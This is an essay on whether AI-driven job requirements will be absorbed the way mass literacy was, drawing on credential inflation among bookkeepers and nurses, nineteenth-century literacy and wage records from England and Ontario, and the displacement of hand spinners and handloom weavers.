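# Rising job requirements and automation: the literacy analogy, credential inflation and the historical record of job loss

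## The literacy analogy and its four claims

The literacy analogy is an argument about how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect employment. Its supporters say that for most of history only a small minority could read, and most work did not require it. Then, they say, almost every job came to require reading, people learned to read, and no permanent class of unemployed illiterates resulted. They expect much the same to happen if AI makes some new skill a condition of getting hired.

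The argument seems to have no single originator. It appears in op-eds, conference talks and policy papers, usually in a sentence or two. Sal Khan, founder of the free online school Khan Academy, gave one of the fuller versions in *We need a big bet on technology literacy and education* (2019). He described reading and calculation as skills that for most of human history belonged to part of the ruling class. Free public schooling spread them to nearly everyone in the United States, and Khan wanted a second effort of that kind for "technology literacy". A commentary from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, likewise calls AI literacy critical in the way that reading and mathematics are.

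Boris Cherny, who heads the AI company Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, compares the spread of programming to the spread of literacy. He told a conference audience in June 2026 that before Gutenberg's press, about a tenth of Europeans could read, and lords and kings employed scribes to read for them. Print cut the cost of books a hundredfold, he said, and over a couple of hundred years schools caught up and literacy rose. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *The head of Claude Code hasn’t ‘written a line of code’* that Cherny expects software to follow the same course. He said that 50 million people in the world could once write software, and that now everyone in the room could.

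Khan and Cherny describe different changes. In Khan's history, the entry requirements for work rise and schools help people meet them. In Cherny's, a tool lowers the requirements and specialists lose their monopoly on the work. Economists call this deskilling, a change in technology or organisation that lets less skilled people do the work. Cherny said in February 2026 that scribes went on to bookbinding and illustration, which they liked better, but he cited only an unnamed historical document. In the same interview, which Munis (2026) covered in *It's going to be painful for a lot of people*, he predicted pain for many software engineers.

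Reconstructed in its strongest form, the argument about a rising bar makes four claims:

1. Technology made reading a condition of most jobs.
2. People who could not read lost access to work.
3. The economy absorbed them without lasting unemployment.
4. The economy will absorb the next requirement, the one AI brings, in the same way.

Khan's own history gives a political motive for teaching people to read, although popular versions of the analogy mostly assume that technology made reading necessary. He credits Thomas Jefferson, who wanted public schools in Virginia because an educated people would be harder to tyrannise. If governments taught children to read for political reasons, employers may have started taking literacy for granted only once most applicants could read.

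The literacy analogy depends more than it seems to on the claim that people who could not read lost access to work. If farms, docks and kitchens kept hiring them, the economy had no displaced workers to absorb, and the absence of mass unemployment is no evidence of what happens when a requirement does shut people out.

Economists often argue that the labour market absorbs workers displaced by technology. Kenneth Rogoff, in Project Syndicate's *King Ludd is Still Dead*, wrote that two centuries of innovation had produced "no sharply rising trend for unemployment", though the adjustment might be long and painful. But he was writing about all technology and the whole workforce, so his claim doesn't show what happened to people who could not read.

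The forecast about AI depends on how far the new requirement resembles reading, which most people turned out to be able to learn. In his talk *Let's teach for mastery*, Khan imagines asking a literate person in Western Europe centuries ago what share of the population could ever learn to read, and thinks the answer would have been far too low. He suspects that people today similarly underestimate how many could learn advanced science. Stuart Elliott, who uses reading levels to compare people with machines in *Artificial Intelligence, Robots, and Work* in Issues in Science and Technology, thinks the outcome depends on whether most workers can acquire the new skills.

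Spreading literacy also took money and time. Khan faults economic optimists for leaving out the cost of mass schooling, which he says grew from 1% of American national income to 5.7% over the twentieth century. He puts the cost of his own proposal at less than an extra 0.1% of national income, because he expects technology to make teaching cheap. In Cherny's account, literacy spread over a couple of hundred years, or seven or eight generations, so almost nobody had to learn to read in mid-career to keep a job. By contrast, he said in February 2026 that the job title "software engineer" would start to disappear by the end of the year.

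Another difference is that printing presses cannot read, so each extra book needed a human reader and cheap print made literacy more useful. AI systems can read and write, and they increasingly direct one another. According to Cherny, another copy of Claude writes the instructions in most Claude Code sessions. He also thinks that engineers still have to understand the principles behind their code, but that this will not matter in a year or two. A skill that goes out of date that quickly is a poor choice for a school curriculum, even if it is useful now.

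### Skills, credentials and the bookkeeper

An entry requirement is whatever a person must have to get hired for a job. Some are skill requirements, which are things a worker must be able to do to perform the job. Others are credential requirements, which are diplomas, degrees or licences that an employer or the law demands, whether or not the job uses what they certify. The literacy analogy is about a skill, but much of the argument about modern hiring is about degrees, and people switch between the two without noticing.

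A bookkeeper in 1900 needed the skills to read, write legibly and add columns of figures correctly. Few employers could also have required a credential such as a high school diploma, because the typical young native-born American had only about six to eight grades of schooling. Scott Alexander's 2018 Slate Star Codex essay *Technological Unemployment* quotes that figure from the economist David Autor.

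By 1980 a high school diploma had become the usual minimum for bookkeeping jobs. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics wrote in *Jobs for Which You Can Qualify If You’re a High School Graduate* (1980), a pamphlet for job seekers, that graduates with courses in business arithmetic, bookkeeping and basic accounting could fill most of these jobs. Some employers preferred a business course at a junior college, and knowing how computers handled the books was "very helpful". Credential and skill still overlapped a good deal, since the diploma the bureau had in mind included lessons in bookkeeping.

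In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' two most recent descriptions of bookkeeping clerks, the typical entry-level education rose but the duties barely changed. The 2012–13 entry in the bureau's career guide, *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, listed a high school diploma. Clerks needed basic arithmetic and some command of spreadsheets and bookkeeping software, and learned the rest on the job in about six months. In 2009 a quarter of them held a two-year college degree or more. By August 2025 the revised entry, under the same title, listed "some college, no degree". Clerks still used addition and subtraction daily, and the bureau still classed the training period as moderate.

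That looks like credential inflation, a rise in the schooling employers demand for a job beyond any rise in the skill it needs. The alternative is upskilling, a real rise in the skill. The bureau's descriptions cannot quite settle which happened to bookkeepers, because they summarise typical practice and do not measure how hard the work is. In the 2025 entry, the bureau adds analytical ability to the qualities a clerk needs and predicts that clerks will spend more time advising clients and less time entering data. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, treat every job as a bundle of tasks. If software removes the easiest tasks, the remaining work is harder on average even though no tasks were added, and a list of duties might look much the same before and after.

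"Credential inflation" has more than one meaning, which causes some confusion. The economist Bryan Caplan, in The World's *This economist says 'degree inflation' is hurting the American job market* (2019), uses it to mean that people need more education to get "the same job" their parents or grandparents got with less. Andrew Gillen, in an article that the John Locke Foundation summarises, applies it to any increase in the credentials for a job and lists upskilling among its causes. Caplan's sense is the useful one here, since the dispute is over whether the job has stayed the same. Theories that treat a degree as a signal of ability or a badge of status explain why an employer might ask for one the work does not need. Studies of job advertisements often use "upskilling" in a looser sense, to mean only that employers listed more skills or more schooling, which they can do without changing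 the work.

### Four tests of absorption

Absorption means that affected people move into other work, and whether it has happened depends on whom one counts. The bureau counted about 1.9 million bookkeeping clerks in 2010 and expected 2.16 million by 2020, but in 2024 it counted 1.6 million. It now projects a further loss of 94,300 jobs by 2034, along with about 170,000 openings a year, all to replace clerks who retire or change occupations. An occupation can therefore shrink with few dismissals if firms do not replace everyone who leaves.

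Rogoff tested absorption by looking at total unemployment. Another test is how later entrants fare, meaning people who start work after a technology has arrived and never held the old job. A school leaver who would once have kept ledgers but becomes a dental hygienist may well be better off. A displaced worker, such as a fifty-year-old clerk whose employer buys accounting software, loses an existing job and whatever that experience was worth to the next employer. A third group never meets the new requirement, in this case people with no college, whether or not they wanted to be bookkeepers. Cohort replacement, in which older workers retire and better-schooled young people take their place, can raise the schooling of the whole workforce without making anyone in the last two groups better off.

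Unemployment can be low even when workers are doing badly by every other measure. Statisticians count people as unemployed only if they have no job and are looking for one. Suppose a town has 1,000 working-age adults, of whom 760 have jobs and 40 are looking. The unemployment rate is 40 out of 800, or 5%. A mill closes and 100 people lose their jobs. Half of them find worse-paid work, and the other half give up looking. Now 710 people have jobs and 40 are looking, so the rate is 40 out of 750, or about 5.3%. The rate has barely changed, but a tenth of the town's adults have either stopped working or taken a pay cut. The participation rate, the share of the population that has a job or is looking for one, falls from 80% to 75%, which reflects the people who gave up looking but not the pay cuts. Khan made the same observation about the United States in 2019, when unemployment was low and participation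 had been declining for two decades.

Schooling itself can keep unemployment down because, as the sociologist Randall Collins pointed out, students are not competing for jobs. Collins (1979), in *The Credential Society*, estimated that the 9.7 million Americans then in college would have added 10% to the labour force, and thought that cutting education back greatly would be economically disastrous. A reader of Alexander's essay extended the idea to the whole industrial era, arguing that technology did put people out of work but that the new categories of pupil and pensioner kept them out of the statistics. In Slate Star Codex's *Highlights From The Comments On Technological Unemployment*, Alexander replied that economists look at people between 25 and 55 partly because few of them are in school or retired, and he doubted that a shorter working life should be called unemployment. His answer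 works for adults in mid-career but less well for the young, for whom an extra four years of study may be an opportunity or just a way to wait for work.

Low participation does not prove that absorption has failed, either. People also leave work to study, to raise children, or because they are ill, and the figures rarely show whether a decent job would have kept them. In *Work, Out of Reach*, the economist Daniel Susskind (2026) distinguishes a shortage of jobs, which he calls structural, from a situation he calls frictional, in which jobs exist but people cannot or will not take them because they lack the skills, live in the wrong place, or feel the work conflicts with their identity. He adds that the distinction means little to the person out of work. Economists more often use "structural unemployment" for long-term joblessness caused by a mismatch between workers and jobs rather than by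 weak total demand.

### Alexander's two conjectures

Alexander tentatively asked in 2018 whether credential requirements might be a cure for automation, and whether they might also be the reason the cure stopped working. He raised these questions after reading a passage in which Autor described the spread of the American high school as a response to declining farm employment and rising industry. Autor argued that education had solved the problem once and could do so again, although past adjustments were "neither rapid, automatic, nor cheap".

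Alexander wondered whether society had lengthened schooling, from primary school to high school to college and beyond, in response to automation. On that view, each wave of machines raised the skill that work demanded, and each generation stayed in school longer to keep up. Trouble would start when a society could no longer afford to add years of schooling, or no longer wanted to. He also asked whether any evidence showed that automation had caused compulsory schooling, and left the question open.

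His rival conjecture, which he credited to Caplan's writing on education, is that rising credential requirements may now stop displaced workers from changing trades as they used to. Alexander's example is an office manager who loses her job and considers nursing, another middle-income occupation. In the past, he wrote, she would have needed about six months of inexpensive training and a lot of learning on the ward. Now she needs a four-year university degree that costs several times what it used to, so she takes a job in fast food. Tyler Cowen, another George Mason economist, had described something similar in the Mercatus Center's *Automation Alone Isn’t Killing Jobs*, with employers asking for degrees where a diploma used to be enough, fire chiefs expected to hold a master's, and licensing rules covering almost a third of the workforce.

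The nursing example overstates the barrier. According to *How unnecessary college degree requirements hurt the working class*, a report from the free-market think tank FREOPP, 73% of registered nurses have at least a four-year degree, up from 46% in 1990. So about a quarter work without one, and Alexander gives no source for the six-month figure. The change is still in the direction he describes. The percentages don't show whether hospitals insisted on the degree, whether nurses chose to get it, or whether the work had become harder and the extra study was worth having.

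Evidence about what happens when employers drop a schooling requirement would help decide between the conjectures. If machines made the work more demanding, people hired without the usual schooling should struggle with it. If employers raised the requirement for other reasons, a firm short of applicants should be able to lower it with little harm to the work. Alexander's two stories may also both be true, of different people. Longer schooling could have helped farmers' children get office jobs and, two generations later, kept a laid-off office manager from becoming a nurse.

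## Whether industrial work required reading, 1750–1900

The literacy analogy starts from the claim that technology made reading a condition of most jobs. England between 1750 and 1900 is a natural place to test this claim, because it industrialised first and nearly all its people could read by 1900. Historians mostly conclude that early factory work there made little use of reading, and that literacy stopped rising while the factories spread. They agree less about how much workers gained from schooling.

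### Signatures as a measure of literacy

English adults were never given a reading test, so historians count signatures. Couples had to sign the marriage register, and those who could not write made a mark instead. Thomas Lister, the first Registrar General of England and Wales, published a national count of the marks in 1839, and historians have since used samples of parish registers to extend the record back to 1754. Vincent (2009), in *The End of Literacy*, quotes Lister, who trusted the method because it covered every class, and every age except children and the very old.

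Signatures can understate or overstate literacy. Some people who made a mark could read but had never learned to write, and some brides may have pretended they could not sign to avoid embarrassing the groom. But signing one's name takes very little learning. Harvey Graff, a historian of literacy, retells a story from a Canadian labour paper of the 1870s about a jailed Englishman who could get bail only by signing his name and taught himself to do it overnight (*Literacy, Jobs, and Industrialization*, a chapter of *The Literacy Myth*, 1979).

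The registers also cover only the people who married in a given year, most of them young. Their signatures reflect what they were taught some 15 years earlier, and the 1880 register leaves out a labourer of 55 who married in his twenties. The registers don't show whether the people who signed ever read anything at work.

By this measure about 60% of English men and 40% of English women were literate around 1800. Vincent's *The Modern History of Literacy* reproduces the Registrar General's figures, which begin in 1841–45, when 32.6% of husbands and 48.9% of wives made a mark instead of signing. By 1913 about 1% of each did. Much of the improvement came before the government ran any schools. Parliament first subsidised elementary teaching in 1833 and accepted responsibility for a national system only in 1870, when about four in five newlyweds could already sign. Until then many working-class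 parents paid an untrained neighbour to teach their children in a front room, and perhaps half a million were still doing so in 1870.

Founders of schools for the poor rarely aimed to supply employers with workers. The number of endowed primary schools in England rose from 314 in 1675 to 1,352 in 1750. *Education and Skills during the First Industrial Revolution in England* (de Pleijt, Koschnick and Wallis, 2026) traces much of that growth to Anglicans who wanted to keep the poor from joining rival Protestant churches. Some patrons also hoped that schooling would prevent rebellion. Jefferson wanted public schools for similar reasons.

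### Literacy in the factory districts

According to the economic historian David Mitch (2010), in *Education and Economic Growth in Historical Perspective*, English literacy and schooling rose only slightly, if at all, between 1750 and 1840, although income per head seems to have grown. The literacy analogy would lead one to expect a clearer rise in those decades. In Lancashire, the centre of the cotton industry, literacy appears to have fallen. Cotton spinners had little use for reading, but their pay rose substantially with experience, so the work did require other skills.

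Graff gathers several explanations. Mills hired children, who seldom got to school if they worked long hours. Factory owners mainly wanted people who arrived on time and kept pace with the machines, and they taught this with bells and work rules. Roger Schofield, who counted signatures in parish registers across England, concluded that many of the new industrial occupations recruited a mainly illiterate workforce. He suspected that literacy was a cultural change eventually produced by economic growth, not a cause of that growth. François Furet and Jacques Ozouf found a similar pattern in the industrial north of France.

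People could also arrange business so that nobody needed to read. A workers' mutual benefit society in Lawrence, Massachusetts, stopped keeping written accounts and issued cardboard checks, white for fifty cents and blue for a dollar. Graff points out that neither the members nor the staff of the society's store had to be able to read numbers.

Job titles give a better idea than signatures of what work demanded. De Pleijt and Weisdorf (2015), in *Human Capital Formation from Occupations*, graded the first recorded occupations of more than 30,000 men in 26 English parishes between 1550 and 1850, using a standard scheme that ranks historical occupations by skill. Unskilled men made up 20% of the sample in the sixteenth century and 39% by the nineteenth, with most of the increase after 1700. Among manual workers the unskilled share rose from 24% to 42%. Weavers, tanners and smiths made up a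 shrinking share of manufacturing workers, and hired labourers replaced small farmers in parts of the countryside. The mix of skills among white-collar workers hardly changed.

This is deskilling, meaning that the typical man's work required less skill over time. However, parish clergy noted an occupation for only 13% of men in the first half-century and 69% in the last. If the early clergy mostly wrote down respectable trades, the sixteenth-century workforce would look more skilled than it was. De Pleijt and Weisdorf found the same trend when they kept only the years with an occupation for at least 95% of the men, and their unskilled shares match scattered national estimates going back to 1688. The evidence still concerns skill in general rather than literacy, so an illiterate weaver counts as more skilled than a labourer who could read.

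A smaller group of workers did make use of schooling. De Pleijt and colleagues combined records of some 3,000 school foundations with about 350,000 apprenticeship contracts from 1711 to 1805 to test whether a new school changed which trades local boys entered. They compared parishes that received a school or a teaching fund early with others that received one later, rather than places with and without schools, because prosperous parishes might have attracted both schools and skilled masters. They also relied on the fact that about 60% of the gifts came through wills, since the timing of a donor's death has little to do with the state of the local economy.

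After a school opened, the number of apprentices in trades that used reading, writing and mathematics rose by about 10%, while apprenticeships in other trades did not change. The increase was mostly in manufacturing, including trades such as engineering and machine building. Parishes with new schools also produced more patents several decades later.

This is compatible with deskilling, because somebody had to build and repair the machines that unskilled workers operated. However, the contracts cover apprentices whose families paid a fee, and most mill hands never served such an apprenticeship. The study also concerns the supply of skilled workers. Boys who could already read and calculate found it cheaper to enter a skilled trade, which is different from employers raising their requirements for everyone.

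Cotton mills elsewhere may have gained more from literate workers than Lancashire's did. Mitch cites James Bessen's 2003 study of the mills at Lowell, Massachusetts, and research on Italy and Japan as finding that literacy substantially raised output per worker in cotton textiles. Some of this research suggests a link between literacy and discipline, so the mills may have gained as much from habits children learned at school as from reading itself. Higher output gave mill owners a reason to prefer literate workers, but literacy was not a job requirement if they still hired people who could not read when literate workers were scarce.

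Factory owners may have begun to support mass schooling later. Mitch summarises an argument by Oded Galor and Omer Moav that owners did so because educated workers made machinery more profitable once industry had accumulated enough of it. Their example is English school reform in the early twentieth century. By then, nearly every newlywed could already sign the marriage register.

### The Hawkesbury contracts

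The Hawkesbury Lumber Company, which cut and milled timber in the Ottawa River valley in Canada, was one of very few employers that left records matching literacy to pay. Each man it hired signed a contract or made his mark, and the ledger gave his occupation and monthly wage. Graff analysed the contracts of 795 men from 1887 to 1903 and found that 413 of them (52%) could sign. Adult literacy in Ontario was above 90%, but the company hired many French Canadians from districts where illiteracy was common.

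Literacy rose with the status of the job. Graff could classify 672 of the men:

| Type of work | Men | Able to sign |
|---|---|---|
| Non-manual | 57 | 89.5% |
| Skilled manual | 119 | 63.9% |
| Semi-skilled | 462 | 36.8% |
| Unskilled | 34 | 32.4% |

All 27 clerks could sign, as could 15 of the 17 foremen, nine of the 11 blacksmiths and ten of the 11 mechanics. Only about half of the 19 carpenters could, and none of the seven ironworkers. The ledgers list 149 teamsters, who drove the horses, and 37% of them signed. Reading was evidently not required for most of these jobs, even in a firm where perhaps a third of the work was factory work.

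The pattern for wages, which Graff had for 752 men, is less regular:

| Monthly wage | Men | Able to sign |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $10 | 12 | 25% |
| $11–20 | 298 | 43% |
| $21–30 | 341 | 49% |
| $31–40 | 48 | 90% |
| $41–50 | 40 | 73% |
| Over $50 | 13 | 77% |

Graff concluded that men who could not sign earned only slightly less. More than four-fifths of the workforce earned between $11 and $30, and within that range literacy made little difference. Illiterate men also received more than their share of the raises that went to workers who could do several jobs over the year. Of the 96 men who were hired more than once, 53 were illiterate, and those 53 were about as likely as the others to get a higher wage the next time.

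His conclusion seems too strong for the better-paid jobs. Of the 101 men on more than $30 a month, 82 could sign. About a fifth of the literate men earned that much, compared with a twentieth of the illiterate ones. If each man is placed at the middle of his wage band, those who could sign averaged about $25.70 and those who could not about $21.50, a gap of 19%. Some of this gap probably has nothing to do with reading. The company did not record ages, and an English-speaking foreman might have owed his job to language or connections. Men at Hawkesbury who could not read had jobs at normal wages, but much poorer odds of moving up.

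### How much schooling paid

School reformers had promised much more than 19%. Horace Mann, the first secretary of the Massachusetts Board of Education, argued in his report of 1842 that education was the most productive investment a community could make, and put the wage advantage of literate workers at 50%. His evidence was a questionnaire to selected manufacturers, two of whom supplied figures. One estimated that workers who could sign their names earned 27% more on average than those who made a mark, and the other estimated 18.5%. They also compared their best-paid literate workers with their worst-paid illiterate ones and found gaps of 66% and 40%.

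Mann apparently averaged the two extreme comparisons. Graff averaged the ordinary ones and got 23%, which he still thought unreliable because it came from two firms and ignored age and ethnicity. The historian Maris Vinovskis, whose analysis Graff follows, considered 10–20% more likely. The Hawkesbury gap, from a different industry half a century later, is near the top of that range.

Mann's manufacturers said more about character than about skill. They described educated workers as more punctual, more reliable and less likely to cause trouble in a labour dispute. An employer who thinks this way may use schooling to screen applicants for jobs that involve no reading. Such screening is in effect a credential requirement, and it could have helped literate workers get ahead without the work becoming any harder.

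Literacy does seem to have helped people move into better occupations. Mitch (2003), in *Literacy and Mobility in Rural versus Urban Victorian England*, linked marriage registers to the censuses of 1851 and 1881 for Birmingham, a centre of metalworking, and for rural Norfolk. Men from unskilled backgrounds had a much better chance of rising in Birmingham, but literacy improved a man's prospects considerably more in Norfolk. Mitch attributes this to differences in how much occupations used basic schooling, which was more useful to an aspiring farm bailiff or village shopkeeper than to a nail-maker or gunsmith.

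Reading was also useful in farming, for keeping accounts and following new methods. Changes other than new technology could make it more valuable. In nineteenth-century Sweden, according to research that Mitch cites, the enclosure of land did so because farmers had to deal with written documents of transfer.

### Jobs closed to non-readers

Reading was most clearly a real condition of hiring in clerical work. Clerks could not do their jobs without it, so the 27 signatures at Hawkesbury are what one would expect. Some jobs on the railways, in the post and in the police also required a man to read an address or a written order, or to write a report. These jobs multiplied in the nineteenth century, and new technology created some of them.

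Employers made exceptions even in jobs that seemed to require reading. In the 1861 census of Hamilton, Ontario, Graff found that two of the city's four mail conductors could not read or write, nor could one of its nine constables and one of its three customs collectors. The numbers are tiny, and a census taker may have got some of them wrong. An illiterate conductor could perhaps manage if he looked after sealed bags and a colleague did the sorting.

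Most manual workers did not need to read to find a job either. Casual workers in Victorian London heard about openings in pubs or by walking round the yards and workshops of their district. Skilled men could use newspaper notices or the local branch of their union. Graff thinks even many skilled workers relied mainly on word of mouth.

### What became of adults who could not read

Graff followed the illiterate adults of three Ontario cities, Hamilton, Kingston and London, from the census of 1861 to that of 1871. Of these adults, 135 worked in skilled trades and 44 in higher-ranking occupations in 1861. Most were poor, although most of the poor could read. In *Persistence, Mobility, and Literacy*, another chapter of the same book, he reports that most of those still in their city ten years later had kept their occupations and many had gained property.

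Only a fifth of the illiterate residents were still there, however, compared with about a third of the literate. Over three or four months in 1861, half of the illiterate household heads disappeared from the records, compared with a fifth of the literate. Graff thinks this difference is too large to be explained by deaths and clerks' omissions. People who are doing well tend to stay, so the illiterate people he could trace were probably the more successful ones. He does not know where the rest went or whether they found anything better.

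Total unemployment does not show what happened to workers who could not read. Britain had no national count of the unemployed in the nineteenth century, and the trade union returns that historians use instead cover mostly skilled men. A labourer who could not read and worked three days a week would not appear in them. The workers whom machines displaced most visibly in these years were hand spinners and handloom weavers, and illiteracy was not the reason they lost their livelihoods.

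The spread of literacy was probably easier to absorb because it was gradual. It happened largely as more literate younger cohorts replaced older ones.

Suppose 40% of workers cannot read, everyone works for 45 years, and workers are spread evenly across those years. Schools then immediately cut illiteracy among new entrants to 5%, and no adult ever learns to read. After 15 years, a third of the workforce has entered since the change, so workforce illiteracy is one-third of 5% plus two-thirds of 40%, or about 28%. After 30 years it is two-thirds of 5% plus one-third of 40%, or about 17%. After 45 years it is 5%, and nobody has retrained or lost a job.

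Whether the change is painless depends on how quickly the jobs open to non-readers disappear. Suppose 600 of every 1,000 jobs are open to them at the start. The table compares a slow decline in those jobs with a fast one.

| Years after the change | Non-readers per 1,000 workers | Jobs open to them, slow decline | Jobs open to them, fast decline | Non-readers left without a job, fast decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
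| 0 | 400 | 600 | 600 | 0 |
| 15 | 283 | 450 | 200 | 83 |
| 30 | 167 | 300 | 100 | 67 |
| 45 | 50 | 150 | 50 | 0 |

If jobs that don't require reading decline slowly, there are always enough of them for the workers who cannot read. If they decline quickly, at least 83 of every 1,000 workers have no job they can do after 15 years. Of the 283 non-readers at that point, 267 were already working when the schools improved, so better schooling for children comes too late for them. By year 45 the shortage is gone, so comparing only the first and last rows would make the transition look like a complete success.

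The figure of 83 is a minimum because it assumes that readers take none of the jobs that non-readers can do. In Hamilton in 1861, three-quarters of unskilled workers were literate. If readers compete for the same work, there can be too few jobs for non-readers even in the slow case. After 15 years, non-readers need 283 of the 450 open jobs, so some will be without work if readers hold more than 167. Employers who prefer readers would cause the same shortage, whether or not the work required reading.

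Victorian England looks more like the slow case. The share of husbands who signed the marriage register with a mark instead of a name took about 70 years to fall from a third to 1%, and early in the nineteenth century close to 40% of men worked in unskilled jobs. Vincent estimates that each generation was on average 20 percentage points more literate than the one before, so in poor neighbourhoods elderly people who could not read lived alongside grandchildren who could. Illiterate old people did not disappear from British records until after 1945. A man who signed with a mark at 25 in 1870 was 55 in 1900, when about 97% of newlyweds could sign their names. He may have kept the same job throughout, or he may have lost it and found that foremen now wanted someone who could read a notice. Marriage registers don't show which happened, and the Ontario evidence ends in 1871 for the cities and 1903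 for the lumber company.

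## Hand spinners and handloom weavers: displacement without a schooling requirement

Hand spinners and handloom weavers, literate or not, lost their livelihoods because machines made their skills worthless. Historians have estimated how many people worked in each trade and how fast the work or pay disappeared, and have partly traced what became of them.

### Hand spinning

Hand spinners used a wheel to draw out and twist wool, flax or cotton into yarn. Nearly all were women and children who worked at home for a fixed price per pound or skein. They stopped spinning at harvest and resumed in winter, when farms had little other work for them.

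Benjamin Schneider, in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, estimates that about 700,000 people spun around 1770, or 8% of the British population. His working paper *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (2023) puts the share of women and children who spun at up to 20%. Britain had no census then, so historians have to estimate these numbers from other records. In *Stranded spinsters*, Humphries and Schneider (2018) used the amount of fibre the country had to spin and the amount one person could spin to conclude that the work of 1750 might have needed more than 500,000 full-time spinners. Most spinners were part-time, so more people than that must have earned something from spinning.

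Spinning machines came into commercial use from about 1770, first for cotton and later for wool and flax. By 1830 they had raised output per spinner more than a hundredfold. Demand for yarn at first grew much more slowly, and hundreds of thousands of jobs had disappeared by the early nineteenth century.

Schneider traced the loss by comparing three surveys. Arthur Young, who toured England around 1770, found spinning in more than half of the places for which he gave information, and work for women was easy to get. Frederick Eden still found only a handful of places short of such work in 1797. In 1834 the Poor Law Commission received replies from 1,563 parishes, of which 34% reported little or irregular work for women and 14% reported none. Schneider also matched places that appear in both Young's books and the 1834 replies. More than 40% of them had spinning in Young's time, but none reported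 it in 1834, when half had little or irregular work for women.

The 1834 replies cannot be used to separate the loss of spinning from other causes, because farms were also hiring fewer people and threshing machines had taken away much of the labourers' winter work. But several parishes mentioned the lost spinning without being asked.

Few spinners could follow the work into the mills. Factory spinning in the 1790s paid roughly twice what hand spinning had, but the early mills stood beside rivers in the Peak District and south-west Lancashire. The mills hired many women and children but few men, so a family that moved there might gain a daughter's wage but lose the father's. Mill owners had trouble recruiting, and many took orphans from the parish authorities. Even in 1851, textile factories employed less than 1% of the population, and more than half of those workers were men and boys.

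Schneider estimates from these figures that about 7.5% of the population had to find other work. The comparison spans 80 years, and almost everyone who spun in 1770 had died by the end of it. It is therefore a better measure of the work no longer available to their daughters and granddaughters than of the spinners' own experience.

Most families fell back on the husband's wage and on parish relief. Humphries and Schneider argue that this helped create the single-male-earner household, which historians usually attribute to families choosing to keep women at home. Men's wages had not yet risen enough to support a family, especially in the low-paid farming counties. Parliament investigated the distress in Lancashire in 1780, but the government did nothing. A booklet published that year proposed taxing the machines.

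Historians disagree about how much income the spinners lost. Robert Allen, another economic historian, believes they earned enough to make inventing a machine worthwhile. Humphries and Schneider found that their pay had never been as high as some observers claimed. In his reply, *Spinning their wheels*, Allen objected that nobody knows how many hours the women in their records worked, so the records cannot show whether hourly pay was high or low. The disagreement matters more for explaining the inventions than for judging the damage, since even a small wage counted in a labourer's household.

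### Handloom weaving

The same machines brought handloom weavers, many of them men, their most prosperous years, because cheap yarn had to be woven and there was not yet a good machine to weave it. *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) compiles estimates of cotton weavers' numbers and pay. Their number rose from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820, then fell to 43,000 in 1850. Their weekly earnings rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 pence (23 shillings) in 1805, then fell back to 75 pence in 1830.

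Pay could swing like this because the weaver got what was left over. A manufacturer supplied the yarn, collected the cloth and paid by the piece. Allen (2016), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, writes the weaver's income as:

weekly income = (price of a piece − cost of yarn − manufacturer's costs and income) × pieces woven per week

In 1800–14 a standard 29-yard piece of cotton for printing sold for an average of 279 pence, including about 189 pence for yarn. Allen calculates that the price would have been 249 pence if weavers had earned only a building labourer's wage. So if the cost of yarn stayed the same, an 11% fall in the price of cloth was enough to reduce a weaver's earnings to those of a labourer.

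William Horrocks patented the first commercially successful power loom in 1803. Its shuttle crossed the cloth about 35 times a minute, allowing for stoppages, compared with 65 for a good hand weaver. It still paid because mills ran 12 to 14 hours a day and hired women, who cost less than male weavers. A separate machine that stiffened the yarn beforehand also let one woman with an assistant mind two looms. Allen estimates that the loom needed 36 to 38 crossings a minute to earn a normal profit while hand weavers' pay was high. If the weavers had earned a labourer's wage, it would have needed about 64, which loom builders reached only around 1820. High pay for hand weavers therefore helped bring in the power loom, which ruined them.

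Handloom weavers in cotton averaged 240 pence a week in 1806 and less than 100 by 1820, as Knowable Magazine reports. The power loom does not explain this first fall in pay, because only a small number of firms had installed one by then. Plain cotton weaving was not especially hard to learn, and the high pay had drawn in a great many people. Overcrowding and the slump after the Napoleonic Wars probably caused much of the early fall, and the power loom then prevented a recovery. David Ricardo, the leading economist of the day, had expected machines to benefit workers but changed his mind after he saw what happened to the weavers, according to the MIT Stone Center's *Industrial Revolution and AI* (2026).

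### Why weavers stayed

Weavers left the trade more slowly than their pay fell. *The Industrial Revolution*, an older economic history, cites an 1840 report by a Mr Hickson, who was surprised to hear from everyone he asked that there were almost as many cotton handlooms as ever.

Hickson's report is hard to square with a steady decline from 240,000 weavers in 1820 to 43,000 in 1850. If nobody took up weaving after 1820, and that year's weavers were spread evenly over a 45-year working life, retirement alone would have cut their number to 80,000 by 1850. Most of the decline could then have happened without anyone changing jobs in mid-career. If there were still 240,000 weavers in 1840, retirement would have left about 187,000 in 1850, and more than 140,000 people must have quit or died early within ten years. Hickson relied on what people told him about looms, and a loom might have stood idle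 half the week. Allen dates the fall in the number of weavers to soon after the wage collapse of the 1820s, which fits the first case better.

The mills offered handloom weavers little alternative work, because power looms created relatively few jobs and women held most of them. In Allen's costings, a power-loom weaver earned 11 shillings (132 pence) a week in 1818, so by 1820 a woman in a mill was probably earning more than the average man at a handloom. A family could send a daughter to the mill while her father kept weaving at home for whatever he could get.

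Moving to a mill town also had drawbacks that wages do not show. Wage comparisons for 1835 in *The Condition of England and the Standard of Living* (1990) suggest that power-loom weavers needed substantial extra pay to put up with high rents and bad sanitation. Weavers in east Lancashire typically worked at home on looms they owned or rented, and some also kept small farms, according to Turner's *The Decline of the Handloom Weaver*. Leaving meant giving up the house, any land and control over their hours. An older man had fewer working years to recover that loss, and mills and other employers had less reason to hire him.

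Low pay also kept handlooms in use, because a machine has to be better to undercut cheap labour. Linen weavers in Ulster still worked by hand in the 1840s, although the cotton power loom needed only small changes to weave linen. After the Famine reduced the population and wages rose in the 1850s, manufacturers there began to install power looms. English weavers could likewise compete with the mills for years by accepting less and less for each piece of cloth.

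### The wage lag

Historians have long disputed whether most workers gained before the 1840s, and so whether spinners and weavers were unlucky exceptions. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, named the period after Friedrich Engels, who had described industrialists growing rich while workers stayed poor. On his figures, output per worker rose by 46% and real wages by 12% between 1780 and 1840, compared with 90% and 123% between 1840 and 1900. He argues that new technology raised the demand for capital and so raised profits, which owners saved and invested. Wages caught up once there was enough capital.

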